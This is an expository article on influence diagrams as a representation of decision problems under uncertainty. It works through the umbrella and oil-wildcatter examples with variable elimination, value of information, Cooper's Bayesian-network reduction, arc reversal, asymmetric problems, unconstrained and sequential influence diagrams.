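# Influence diagrams as a common representation of sequential decisions, Markov decision processes and partially observable Markov decision processes

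## What an influence diagram is

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem under uncertainty. Its nodes are decisions, chance events and payoffs. Its arrows show which of these depend on which, and what the decision maker knows when making each decision. Each chance event has a table of probabilities, and each payoff has a table of values. The graph and tables together define the problem completely, so a computer can work out the best plan. The graph alone is simple enough to discuss with people without the tables.

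Decision analysts, who advise firms and governments on hard choices, have used these diagrams for about half a century. *Fifty years of decision analysis in operational research* (Borgonovo, Jose and colleagues, 2026) reviews three graphical models for choice under uncertainty: decision trees, belief networks (graphs of chance variables only, or Bayesian networks) and influence diagrams. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) cite recent applications, such as a cancer screening programme in Finland and the working life of ageing subsea pipelines.

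### Where the diagrams came from

The decision tree, an older tool, branches at every choice and every chance event, so each complete course of events has its own path from root to tip. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 paths. In 1973 the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute was modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to measure the value of the agency's information. The region had too many scenarios for a conventional tree, according to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, and the group first drew influence diagrams to get smaller trees with fewer probabilities to estimate. The diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) credits Allen Miller with inventing the graphical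 convention and Ronald Howard with naming it.

Howard's 1960 book, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, had set out policy iteration, a way of solving Markov decision processes (decision problems with many stages and a visible state) by repeatedly improving a strategy. Howard and James Matheson then described influence diagrams in a 1981 technical report. For more than two decades no journal published the report and copies were hard to find, until *Decision Analysis* reprinted it in a special issue that Horvitz (2005) introduced in *From the Guest Editor*. The reprinted paper, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), offered "a formal description of the problem that can be treated by computers" which people without technical training could also read. Horvitz dates the diagrams to the late 1970s, while Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date them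 to the middle of the decade. The difference fits a method that developed over the years after the Gulf project.

### Expected utility and an umbrella

A commuter decides in the morning whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.3. The commuter rates the four possible outcomes from 0 to 100, and decision theorists call such ratings utilities.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 60 | 80 |
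| Leave it at home | 0 | 100 |

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 80 = 74. Leaving it has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70, so taking it is better. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling every utility or adding ten points to each leaves the same action best. Utility does not have to be proportional to money. For a cautious client, an analyst can let each additional thousand euros add less utility than the one before.

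In the influence diagram of this problem, a circle represents the weather (a chance variable), a square represents the choice of whether to carry an umbrella, and a diamond represents the utility. Arrows run from the circle and the square to the diamond because the utility depends on both. No arrow joins the circle and the square, because the commuter does not know the weather when leaving home and carrying an umbrella does not change it.

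Now the commuter first hears a forecast, either "wet" or "fair". A conditional probability table records how accurate the forecaster is. It has one row for each state of the variable the forecast depends on, and each row adds up to 1.

| | Forecast "wet" | Forecast "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| If it will rain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| If it will stay dry | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Multiplication gives the joint distribution of weather and forecast, which is the probability of every combination of the two. Rain with a wet forecast has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, rain with a fair forecast 0.06, a dry day with a wet forecast 0.07, and a dry day with a fair forecast 0.63.

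The general rule has the same shape. Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams*, write the joint distribution of all the variables on a graph as a product with one factor per variable:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{v} P\big(x_v \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(v)}\big)$$

Here pa(v) means the parents of v, the nodes with an arrow into it. A distribution of this form is said to factorise over the graph. Leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities needed to specify the distribution. An arbitrary joint distribution of ten yes-or-no variables takes 1,023 numbers to specify, but 19 are enough if each variable depends only on the one before it.

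### Nodes and arrows

An influence diagram adds decisions and payoffs to such a probability network. *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams and finite-horizon partially observable decision processes* (Hansen, 2021) defines it as having five components: a directed graph without cycles, a set of chance variables, a set of decision variables, a probability table for each chance variable and a payoff table for each value node. All variables have finitely many states. The meaning of an arrow depends on the kind of node it enters.

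| Arrow into | Meaning | In the umbrella problem |
|---|---|---|
| A chance node (circle) | The probabilities depend on the variable at the tail | Weather → Forecast |
| A decision node (square) | The decision maker knows the variable at the tail when choosing | Forecast → Umbrella |
| A value node (diamond) | The payoff is a function of the variable at the tail | Weather → Utility and Umbrella → Utility |

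Arrows into decision nodes are called information arcs. Unlike the other arrows, they show what the decision maker knows at the time of each decision. An information arc means only that a fact is available, not that it must be used. *Information/Relevance Influence Diagrams* (2013) points out that the decision maker is free to ignore the fact, and would prefer a rule that uses as few facts as possible without losing expected utility.

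An arrow into a chance node does not have to run from cause to effect. The commuter's diagram could instead have the arrow from Forecast to Weather. The probability of a wet forecast would then be 0.31, and the probability of rain after a wet forecast would be 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77. The four joint probabilities would be the same. The reversed version is closer to what the commuter needs at the door, but the original table holds the probabilities a weather service could measure.

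When a choice changes the odds of a chance event, as fertiliser changes a harvest, the arrow runs from the decision node into the chance node. The fertiliser decision has no probabilities until someone chooses a rule for making it, so the entries in the harvest table become conditional probabilities in the strict sense only once that rule is in place. Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, therefore treat the table as a family of distributions, one for each state of the parents.

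Howard and Matheson's original model had a single payoff. Hansen uses the now common extension that allows several value nodes and adds up their payoffs. If the commuter loses 2 points by looking up the forecast, for example, a second value node can hold that loss. Value nodes have no outgoing arrows. A chance or decision node without outgoing arrows, such as the colour of a neighbour's car, doesn't affect any payoff, so the analyst can delete it without changing the best plan.

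### Strategies and the maximum expected utility

A policy is the rule for one decision. It prescribes an alternative for every combination of states of the decision's parents or, if the decision maker may randomize, a probability for each alternative. A strategy is the set of policies for all the decisions in the diagram. Writers on Markov decision processes often call the whole set a policy. The commuter has one decision with two alternatives, and the forecast has two states, so there are four deterministic policies. Always taking the umbrella yields 74, never taking it yields 70, taking it only after a wet forecast yields 83, and taking it only after a fair forecast yields 61.

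To get these figures for any diagram, treat each policy as one more probability table. A strategy q, with a policy δ for each decision d, then fixes a joint distribution over all the chance variables in C and all the decisions in D:

$$P_q(x)=\prod_{c\in C} P\big(x_c\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(c)}\big)\;\prod_{d\in D}\delta_d\big(x_d\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(d)}\big)$$

The first product belongs to the world and the second to the decision maker. The expected utility of the strategy is the total payoff of each combination x, weighted by its probability, and the maximum expected utility problem is to find the strategy for which this is highest:

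$$\mathrm{MEU}=\max_{q}\ \sum_{x} P_q(x)\sum_{u} U_u\big(x_{\mathrm{pa}(u)}\big)$$

The inner sum runs over the value nodes u, each with its payoff table U. If the commuter follows the forecast, four of the eight combinations have probability zero because the policy rules them out. The other four give 0.24 × 60 + 0.07 × 80 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.63 × 100 = 83. Solving an influence diagram means finding a strategy that reaches the maximum, together with its value.

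The decision maker never needs to randomise. Suppose an optimal strategy randomises at some point, say after a fair forecast. With everything else held fixed, its expected utility is a weighted average of what the alternatives at that point would give, so it cannot exceed the expected utility of the best one. Always choosing the best alternative there is therefore at least as good, and the same step works wherever else the strategy randomises. Hansen states the result for a single decision maker who remembers everything, but the argument does not depend on memory, and Parmentier and colleagues state it without that assumption. The search for an optimal strategy can therefore be limited to strategies that don't randomise, which are finite in number, though there can be enormously many.

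### No forgetting

With more than one decision, it matters what the decision maker remembers. Suppose the commuter also decides in the evening, after looking at the sky, whether to walk home or take the bus. The traditional assumption, known as no forgetting or perfect recall, is that whatever the decision maker knew or chose at one decision remains known at every later one. Under this assumption, the commuter still knows the morning's forecast and whether the umbrella is in the bag. It comes with a second assumption, that the decisions have a fixed order in time.

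Some authors draw the arrows that this implies and others leave them out. Lauritzen and Nilsson draw them, so their evening decision would have arrows from the forecast and the umbrella as well as from the sky. Hansen leaves them implied to keep the picture legible. *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (2013) requires them to be left out, so a chance node has an information arc into at most one decision, the earliest at which its state is known. The reader has to find out which convention applies, because the same drawing can define two different problems. If the evening decision has a single arrow, from the sky, the commuter remembers the morning under Hansen's convention but has forgotten it under Lauritzen and Nilsson's. Under either convention, the decision maker remembers only things once observed or chosen. A commuter who recalls the forecast does not thereby learn what led the forecaster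 to issue it.

Under no forgetting, the table for a policy grows exponentially with the number of past observations and decisions. The evening policy needs a row for each combination of forecast, umbrella and sky, so it has eight rows and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible policies. If a problem has one yes-or-no observation before each yes-or-no decision, the tenth decision has 2¹⁹ rows, more than half a million. People also forget, and organisations split decisions among staff who do not share all they know, so a later variant, the one for the pig breeder who keeps no records, drops the assumption.

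What the assumption buys is a formula that settles the decisions one at a time. Write Y₁ for the chance variables observed before the first decision D₁, Y₂ for those observed between D₁ and D₂, and so on up to the last decision Dₙ. Write X for the chance variables that nobody ever observes, and R for the payoff tables. Then, as Hansen gives it,

$$\mathrm{MEU}=\sum_{Y_1}\max_{D_1}\cdots\sum_{Y_n}\max_{D_n}\sum_{X}\ \prod_{c\in C}P\big(c\mid \mathrm{pa}(c)\big)\ \Big(\sum_{R}R\big(\mathrm{pa}(R)\big)\Big)$$

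The calculation works backwards. It averages over what stays hidden, finds the best last action for each thing the decision maker might know by then, averages over the last observations, and repeats these steps back to the start. The commuter's morning problem needs only one round. After a wet forecast, taking the umbrella contributes 0.24 × 60 + 0.07 × 80 = 20, and leaving it contributes 7. After a fair forecast, taking it contributes 54 and leaving it 63. The better contributions, 20 and 63, add up to 83.

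Two sums in this formula can be swapped, and so can two maxima, but in general a sum and a maximum cannot. In the umbrella problem, if the maximum moves outside both sums, one choice has to serve for every forecast and the result falls to 74, the commuter's value without a forecast. If it moves inside the sum over the weather, the result rises to 88, the value for a commuter who knows the actual weather. All three calculations use the same tables and differ only in the position of the maximum, which the information arcs fix.

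### d-separation

The graph alone can often show, without any numbers, that some information is useless for a decision. The test for this, called d-separation, determines whether one variable can carry information about another when the states of a third set of variables are already known.

Information travels along trails, which are sequences of nodes joined by arrows pointing either way. Two arrows can meet at a node on a trail in three patterns:

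- In a chain, such as rain → wet road → slow traffic, rain makes slow traffic likelier, but news of the rain adds nothing for someone who already knows that the road is wet.
- With a common cause, such as forecast ← weather → wet road, a wet forecast makes a wet road likelier, though not for someone who knows the weather.
- With a common effect, such as rain → wet lawn ← sprinkler, rain and sprinkler have nothing to do with each other until someone sees the wet lawn, after which news that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely.

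The common effect is the pattern that people find strange, and a calculation helps explain it. Suppose it rains with probability 0.3, the sprinkler runs on half of all days regardless of the weather, and either one is enough to wet the lawn. The lawn is then wet with probability 0.65, and an observer who sees it wet should raise the probability of rain to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46. If the observer then learns that the sprinkler was on, the sprinkler fully explains the wet lawn, and the probability of rain drops back to 0.3.

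Knowing the state of the middle node therefore blocks a trail in a chain or at a common cause. A trail through a common effect is blocked until the observer learns the state of the middle node or of anything downstream of it, such as muddy footprints from the lawn. A set of variables d-separates two others if every trail between them is blocked at one or more nodes. Lauritzen and Nilsson use the fact that the two variables are then independent, given that set, under any strategy for the diagram. Variables can also be independent without being d-separated. If a forecaster says "wet" or "fair" on the toss of a coin, the diagram still has an arrow from the weather to the forecast, so the two are not d-separated, but the forecast is worthless. The d-separation test can therefore prove that information is useless, but proving that it is useful requires the diagram's tables.

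Judea Pearl and other researchers in artificial intelligence developed the d-separation test in the 1980s. They had little contact with decision analysis at the time, and Bielza and colleagues report Pearl's view that this reduced the effect of influence diagrams on research into automated reasoning. The two lines of work have long since joined, and d-separation is now routinely used on diagrams that contain decisions. Suppose that the commuter hears the forecast on the radio and also reads a copy of it in the newspaper. The copy has an information arc into the umbrella decision, but given the forecast and the choice made, every trail from the copy to the payoff is blocked. The analyst can therefore delete the arc, which shrinks the commuter's policy table from four rows to two.

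## An oil prospector with one test to buy

The commuter's forecast was free, but information usually costs something. The textbook example of buying it is Howard Raiffa's oil wildcatter, a prospector who drills on unproven land. The site may be dry, wet (some oil) or soaking (a lot of oil), and the wildcatter finds out which only by drilling. Before drilling, the wildcatter may pay for a seismic test, which shows the pattern of the rock underneath. A closed pattern suggests a lot of oil, an open pattern some, and a diffuse pattern little.

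Hansen gives these numbers for the problem. The last three columns hold the probability of each test result for a site of that kind.

| Oil | Probability | Payoff from drilling | Closed | Open | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | −70 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Wet | 0.3 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Soaking | 0.2 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The test costs 10, and a wildcatter who doesn't drill earns nothing. The calculation treats monetary payoffs as utilities, so the wildcatter is risk-neutral.

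### The diagram and the tree

In the drawing below, round brackets mark chance nodes, square brackets mark decisions and angle brackets mark payoffs.

```
  (Oil) ------------------> <Drilling payoff>
    |                          ^
    v                          |
(Result) -----------------> [Drill?]
    ^
    |
[Test?] ------------------> <Cost of test>
```

The result depends on the oil and on whether the wildcatter tests. The arrow from Result to Drill? is the only information arc the diagram needs. The no-forgetting assumption means the wildcatter also remembers whether there was a test, so the diagram can omit the arc from the test decision to the drilling decision. Oil has no arrow into either decision because nobody sees the oil until after drilling.

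The diagram's tables hold 29 numbers: three for the oil, eighteen for the result (nine with a test and nine without), two for the cost of the test and six for the drilling payoff. Hansen sets each of the nine probabilities for a result without a test to 1/3. These represent the absence of a result, because a pattern that is equally likely on dry and soaking land gives no information about the oil.

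A decision tree for the same problem starts with the choice to test or not, continues with the three results if there is a test, then with the choice to drill or not, and ends with the three kinds of site if the wildcatter drills. It has ten branching points and sixteen tips, so it is easy to draw. One weakness of the tree is that its branches need the probability of oil after a closed pattern, whereas a geologist who has tested many known sites can supply the probability of a closed pattern where there is oil. Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, counts this as a major drawback, because the analyst has to apply Bayes' theorem before the tree is complete. The influence diagram uses the geologist's numbers as they are, and the computer applies the theorem.

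The tree's other weakness is how quickly it grows. Suppose the payoff also depends on next year's oil price, which may be low, middling or high. The diagram gains one circle and one arrow, and its drilling table grows from six entries to eighteen. In the tree, each of the twelve tips that follow drilling splits into three, so the total rises from sixteen tips to forty.

### Solving the diagram one variable at a time

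Variable elimination works directly on the diagram's tables. At each step the algorithm picks a variable and replaces every table that includes it with new tables that don't. It sums over chance variables and maximises over decisions. The number left after it has eliminated every variable is the maximum expected utility.

Write O for the oil, S for the seismic result, T for the decision to test, D for the decision to drill, R₁ for the cost of the test and R₂ for the drilling payoff. The formula for the maximum expected utility becomes

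$$\mathrm{MEU}=\max_{T}\ \sum_{S}\ \max_{D}\ \sum_{O}\ P(O)\,P(S\mid O,T)\,\big(R_1(T)+R_2(O,D)\big)$$

The algorithm works from the inside out, so it processes oil, drill, result and test in that order. Hansen points out that no other order is valid here, because a sum and a maximum cannot in general be swapped.

Oil appears in two probability tables, its own and the one for the test result. Multiplying them gives the probability of each combination of oil and result, and adding up each row gives the probability of that result.

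| | Dry | Wet | Soaking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, closed | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Test, open | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Test, diffuse | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| No test, each of the three patterns | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.333 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities of oil conditional on the test result, which the tree needed from the start. The algorithm then uses these probabilities to average the drilling payoff.

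| | Dry | Wet | Soaking | Expected payoff of drilling | Of not drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, closed | 0.208 | 0.375 | 0.417 | 87.5 | 0 |
| Test, open | 0.429 | 0.343 | 0.229 | 32.9 | 0 |
| Test, diffuse | 0.732 | 0.220 | 0.049 | −30.5 | 0 |
| No test, any pattern | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 | 0 |

After a closed pattern, for example, the average payoff from drilling is 0.208 × (−70) + 0.375 × 50 + 0.417 × 200 = 87.5. In the last row, the invented patterns leave the probabilities of oil unchanged, as they should.

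**Drill.** Only the table of expected payoffs includes the drilling decision. The algorithm keeps the larger number in each row and records which action produced it. This record is the wildcatter's policy for drilling.

| | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Test, closed | Drill | 87.5 |
| Test, open | Drill | 32.9 |
| Test, diffuse | Don't drill | 0 |
| No test, any pattern | Drill | 20 |

The algorithm averages these values over the patterns. With a test, the average is 0.24 × 87.5 + 0.35 × 32.9 + 0.41 × 0 = 32.5. Without a test, it is 20, because all three invented patterns have that value.

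**Test.** What is left is a choice between two numbers, once the cost of the test comes in.

| | Value of the drilling decision | Cost of test | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 32.5 | −10 | 22.5 |
| No test | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The best strategy is to buy the test, then drill if the pattern is closed or open and not drill if it is diffuse. Its expected utility is 22.5.

We can check the result by listing the strategy's possible outcomes. With probability 0.41, the wildcatter doesn't drill and loses the 10 spent on the test. A dry hole loses 80, including the test, and has probability 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. A wet well earns 40 net with probability 0.21, and a soaking one earns 190 net with probability 0.18. The expected value is again 22.5. The test cuts the chance of drilling a dry hole from 0.5 to 0.2, but there is also a 0.11 chance of abandoning a site that has oil.

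### What the test is worth

The value of information is the increase in maximum expected utility that it brings, before subtracting its cost. The drilling decision is worth 32.5 with the test and 20 without it, so the test is worth 12.5. The wildcatter gains 2.5 by buying the test at a price of 10, but should drill without it if the price is 13.

The test's value of 12.5 comes entirely from the diffuse pattern. After either of the other two patterns the wildcatter drills, as they would without the test. After a diffuse pattern, which has probability 0.41, the wildcatter avoids an expected loss of 30.5 by not drilling, and 0.41 × 30.5 ≈ 12.5. A test has value only if its result can change a decision. If a soaking well paid more than 825 instead of 200, drilling would be worthwhile even after a diffuse pattern, and the same test, just as accurate, would be worth nothing. The diagram would look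 the same, so d-separation could not reveal that the test had lost its value.

An information arc from Oil to Drill? represents perfect information, because the wildcatter then knows how much oil there is before choosing. The wildcatter drills only wet and soaking sites, and earns 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 55 on average. That is 35 more than drilling without a survey, so no survey can be worth more than 35 to this wildcatter. The diagrams with and without perfect information differ only in that arc. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) also puts pairs of diagrams side by side to make explicit what the decision maker knows and when.

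### Letting a Bayesian network choose

By the late 1980s, programs for Bayesian networks could calculate the probability of any variable given the states of others, but they could not represent decisions or payoffs. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 1988) showed how to use them on decision problems by turning the payoff into the probability of a yes-or-no variable V.

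Let v be the payoff for a given combination of the value node's parents. Then V is true with probability

$$P(V=\text{true}\mid \mathrm{pa}(V))=\frac{v(\mathrm{pa}(V))+k_2}{k_1},\qquad k_1=v_{\max}-v_{\min},\quad k_2=-v_{\min}$$

This rescales the payoffs so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. An action's expected payoff is k₁ times the probability that V is true, minus k₂, so the action that makes V most likely also has the highest expected payoff.

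Cooper's method assumes one value node, so the wildcatter's two payoffs must be added together. The worst total is −80, for a dry hole drilled after a test, and the best is 200, for a soaking well drilled without a test. So k₁ = 280 and k₂ = 80.

| Probability that V is true | Dry | Wet | Soaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, drill | 0 | 0.429 | 0.964 |
| Test, don't drill | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| No test, drill | 0.036 | 0.464 | 1 |
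| No test, don't drill | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 |

Next, Cooper turns the decisions into chance nodes and deletes the arrows into them, keeping a separate list of what the decision maker knows at each decision. A chance node needs probabilities, and any values other than 0 and 1 work, because the method always fixes the decision before querying the network.

The program then answers questions such as "how likely is V, given a test, a closed pattern and drilling?"

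| | V true if drilling | V true if not | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, closed | 0.563 | 0.25 | Drill |
| Test, open | 0.367 | 0.25 | Drill |
| Test, diffuse | 0.141 | 0.25 | Don't drill |
| No test | 0.357 | 0.286 | Drill |

For the first decision, the method multiplies the better number in each of the first three rows by the probability of its pattern and adds the results: 0.24 × 0.563 + 0.35 × 0.367 + 0.41 × 0.25 = 0.366. This is higher than the 0.357 without a test. Converting both numbers back into money gives the same values as before, 280 × 0.366 − 80 ≈ 22.5 with the test and 280 × 0.357 − 80 ≈ 20 without it.

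Shachter and Peot (2013), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, run the question the other way. They give every alternative of a decision the same prior probability, enter "V is true" as if someone had observed it, and ask which alternative is now the most probable. It sounds odd to assume success and ask what must have led to it. But by Bayes' theorem

$$P(d\mid V=\text{true},r)=\frac{P(V=\text{true}\mid d,r)\,P(d\mid r)}{P(V=\text{true}\mid r)}$$

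where d is the alternative and r is what the decision maker knows. The prior P(d | r) is the same for every alternative and the denominator doesn't involve d, so the most probable alternative is the one with the highest expected utility. For the wildcatter, drilling has probability 0.69 after a closed pattern, 0.60 after an open one and 0.36 after a diffuse one. The advantage is that a single query yields the whole policy table. The method then enters this policy as the probability table of Drill? and repeats the query for the test, which comes out at 0.506.

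Cooper's reduction matters mostly because it lets any method for Bayesian networks, exact or approximate, be used for decisions. Some approximate methods give a lower and an upper bound on a probability and narrow the gap as they run, so the calculation can stop as soon as one alternative's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others. Others estimate the probability by simulation. The closer the alternatives are, the more computation is needed. After a closed pattern, the values are 0.563 and 0.25, and a few dozen simulated sites would be enough to tell them apart. The values of testing and not testing are much closer, at 0.366 and 0.357. Simulating V as a yes-or-no draw, with the drilling policy already fixed, takes about 23,000 sites for each alternative before the difference reaches two standard errors.

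Cooper notes that the recursion in the exact method in effect builds and solves a decision tree as it goes. This avoids storing large tables, but the program may repeat the same calculations many times unless it saves intermediate results.

### Removing nodes and reversing arrows

Howard and Matheson had solved their diagrams by unfolding them into trees. Ross Shachter's 1986 paper *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* gave an algorithm that solves any well-formed diagram without building a tree. It removes nodes from the diagram one at a time until only the value node is left. Scott Olmsted had described the technique in a dissertation three years earlier.

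Under the rules Shenoy sets out, the algorithm can remove a chance node once its only arrow leads to the value node, by averaging the payoff over the chance node's states. It can remove a decision once the decision maker knows all the value node's other parents at that point, by taking the best alternative. If a chance node still has an arrow to another chance node, the algorithm first reverses that arrow by applying Bayes' theorem, and each of the two nodes inherits the other's parents.

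Applied to the wildcatter, with both payoffs merged into one value node, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Oil has an arrow to Result, so the algorithm reverses it. Result now has the probabilities 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41 after a test. Oil has the probabilities of the second table above, and its parents are Result and Test?.
2. Oil now leads only to the value node, and the algorithm removes it. The value node inherits Result and Test? as parents.
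3. Drill? goes next, by taking the better action for each result.
4. Result goes, by averaging over the patterns.
5. Test? goes, and the value node holds 22.5.

Shachter's algorithm produces the same numbers as variable elimination, in the same order. Each step leaves a proper influence diagram, so an analyst can stop after any step and look at a smaller problem. But a proper influence diagram needs a conditional probability table for every chance node, and producing these tables takes divisions that the answer doesn't require. For example, the closed pattern contributes 0.05 × (−70) + 0.09 × 50 + 0.10 × 200 = 21 to the final average. The algorithm divides the joint probabilities by 0.24, gets 87.5, and later multiplies by 0.24 to get 21 back, as the elimination above also did. Someone working by hand can skip both steps and add 21 for the closed pattern to 11.5 for the open one, which gives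 32.5. Shenoy devised another kind of diagram, the valuation network, that doesn't require conditional tables and so avoids the unnecessary divisions.

With one hidden variable, the diagram saves little arithmetic over a tree, but it saves more when hidden variables form a chain. In Shenoy's medical example, a disease causes a pathological state, the state causes a symptom, and the physician sees only the symptom before deciding on treatment. The tree method calculates the probabilities of all eight combinations, then uses them to recalculate the probabilities with the symptom first, which takes 30 arithmetic operations. Arrow reversal takes 20, reversing the arrow between disease and state and then the one between state and symptom. Both methods need another 29 operations, so the totals are 59 and 49. The difference is small for three variables, but the table of all combinations doubles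 with every further yes-or-no variable, while the arithmetic for the reversals grows by only a fixed amount for each link.

### Results that never happened

The main objection is to the nine probabilities of 1/3. A wildcatter who doesn't test gets no pattern, but the diagram requires every variable to have a state in every scenario, so the analyst has to make one up.

The invented probabilities in the "no test" columns do no harm in this problem as long as they are the same for dry, wet and soaking land. The program cannot check this. If an analyst copies the real test's probabilities into those columns, the model gives the wildcatter the test result for free, and the program will report a maximum expected utility of 32.5 and recommend not buying the test.

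Giving Result a fourth state, "no result", represents the problem more accurately. This state has probability 1 when there is no test and 0 when there is one. The tables become larger, and the drilling policy then has a row for each of the eight combinations of Test? and Result, although only four of them can occur.

Bielza and colleagues sort such irregularities, or asymmetries, by what varies between scenarios: the possible states of a chance variable, the available alternatives, or the order in which things happen and become known. The wildcatter's alternatives don't vary, but their main example has all three kinds of asymmetry. An electric utility can build a conventional reactor, an advanced one or none, and may first pay 1 billion dollars to test the components of the advanced design. If the test result is bad, the regulator forbids the advanced reactor. The best plan is to run the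 test and build the advanced reactor only if the result is excellent, which gives an expected profit of about 8.13 billion dollars. A tree for this problem has 21 scenarios. The influence diagram needs a "no result" state and a huge artificial loss for building a forbidden reactor, and it unfolds into 144 scenarios.

*Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams* (Qi, Zhang and Poole, 2013) examines how this affects the computation, using the example of a used-car buyer who can choose among several mechanical tests, one of which allows a follow-up. When the buyer finally decides whether to buy, the diagram's policy table has 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 96 rows. Under the rules of the problem, only 12 of these can occur, but a standard algorithm works out a best action for all 96.

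Their remedy leaves the graph unchanged and gives each decision a framing function, which lists the alternatives available in each state of knowledge. For example, the follow-up test is available only if the buyer chose the first test that leads to it. The algorithm then builds a decision tree from the diagram, drops every branch with probability zero, and uses a Bayesian-network program to compute the probabilities it needs. This eliminates the wasted computation, but the invented states remain in the tables and the graph doesn't show the framing functions.

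### Two tests and no fixed order

Having more than one test creates a deeper problem, because the decisions in the diagram must have a fixed order. Suppose a second firm offers the wildcatter a magnetic survey for 2. The survey comes out "promising" with probability 0.3 on dry land, 0.5 on wet land and 0.7 on soaking land, and its result is independent of the seismic result given the amount of oil.

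If the analyst puts the seismic decision first in the diagram, the best plan is to skip that test, buy the magnetic survey and drill if the result is promising, which is worth 23. If the analyst puts the magnetic survey first, the best plan is to buy it, drill at once if the result is promising, and otherwise buy the seismic test too and drill unless the pattern is diffuse, which is worth 23.65. Each plan is optimal for its diagram, but the problem lets the wildcatter choose the order of the tests, and the analyst has unintentionally fixed it.

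With two tests, the analyst can draw a diagram for each order and choose the better one. Three tests have six possible orders, but the bigger problem is that the best second test may depend on the result of the first. None of the six diagrams can represent such a plan.

The standard way around this is to give the diagram a "first test" decision and a "second test" decision, each with the alternatives seismic, magnetic and none. Each is followed by a result node with six states, which cover every result of either test and no result. The drilling policy then has (3 × 6)² = 324 rows, although the wildcatter's knowledge can take only twelve forms, from four possibilities for the seismic test (closed, open, diffuse or not done) and three for the magnetic survey. Jensen and Nielsen (2013) draw such a diagram for two medical tests in *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty*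 and call the result "quite inhuman" for more than two. The diagram was also meant to be readable by a client, who learns nothing about oil from a node called "first test".

### Leaving the order open

An unconstrained influence diagram drops the rule that a directed path must run through all the decisions. *Unconstrained Influence Diagrams* (Jensen and Vomlelová, 2013) opens with the example of a king who has to set his daughter's suitor three tasks, in any order, and may retire or start a war along the way. The wildcatter's diagram has separate decisions for the seismic test and the magnetic survey, with no directed path between them. Each leads to its own result, and both results lead to the Drill? decision.

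The one new symbol is a double circle, which marks chance variables that the decision maker will eventually see. Such a variable becomes visible as soon as the last decision that leads to it has been made. The seismic result, for example, becomes visible after the seismic decision, whenever that is made. The analyst no longer has to invent an order, but still has to add a "no result" state to each result in case the wildcatter declines the test.

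A solution now needs a rule for what to decide next, given everything known so far, as well as policies. For the wildcatter, the rule starts with the magnetic survey. The algorithm finds such rules by building a second graph, in which each path is an order that might be best, and then eliminating variables backwards along every path. Where two paths meet, it keeps the higher expected utility for each state of knowledge and records which path it came from. The second graph stays small partly because it can leave out paths that delay a free observation, since seeing one early never hurts. Also, two decisions with no new observation between them can be swapped without changing the result.

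Even so, the graph can have about 2ⁿ nodes for n decisions. Jensen and Vomlelová's program solved the king's problem in 30 seconds. On problems with no constraint on the order, it needed 8 minutes for nine decisions and ran out of memory at ten. Computers have far more memory now than in 2002, when Jensen and Vomlelová published these figures, but each extra decision still roughly doubles both the number of nodes and the size of their tables. Bielza and colleagues add that the format suits diagnosis and troubleshooting, where the question is which tests to run, and not decision problems in general.

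### Drawing the order separately

The other reply is to draw both how the variables depend on each other and the order of events. Covaliu and Oliver's *Representation and Solution of Decision Problems Using Sequential Decision Diagrams* did this with two graphs, an ordinary influence diagram for the dependencies and a compact diagram for the order. Bielza and colleagues object that the two graphs can disagree. In the reactor problem, the test result has four states in one graph and three in the other.

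Sequential influence diagrams (Jensen, Nielsen and Shenoy, 2006) keep the solid arrows for probabilities and payoffs and add dashed arrows to the same drawing for the order of events. A dashed arrow can carry a condition for following it, called a guard. The diagram for the prospector with one test needs four dashed arrows.

| Dashed arrow | Followed when |
|---|---|
| Test? → Result | The wildcatter tests |
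| Test? → Drill? | The wildcatter doesn't test |
| Result → Drill? | Always |
| Drill? → Oil | The wildcatter drills |

Now a wildcatter who doesn't test goes straight to the drilling decision, and the diagram doesn't have to specify what the pattern would have been. The table for Result contains only its nine real probabilities. A guard can also restrict the choice itself. In the reactor problem, a condition on the arrow from the building decision to the advanced reactor's outcome replaces the huge artificial loss.

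The analyst can leave an order open by drawing a dotted line around a group of nodes. With a seismic and a magnetic test, the two test decisions and their results would sit inside the line, and a dashed arrow would lead from the group to the Drill? decision. Dashed arrows may form a loop, as long as the guards break it before anyone reaches it. Jensen and colleagues use a loop to model a doctor who must choose a treatment today and may or may not get a test result in time.

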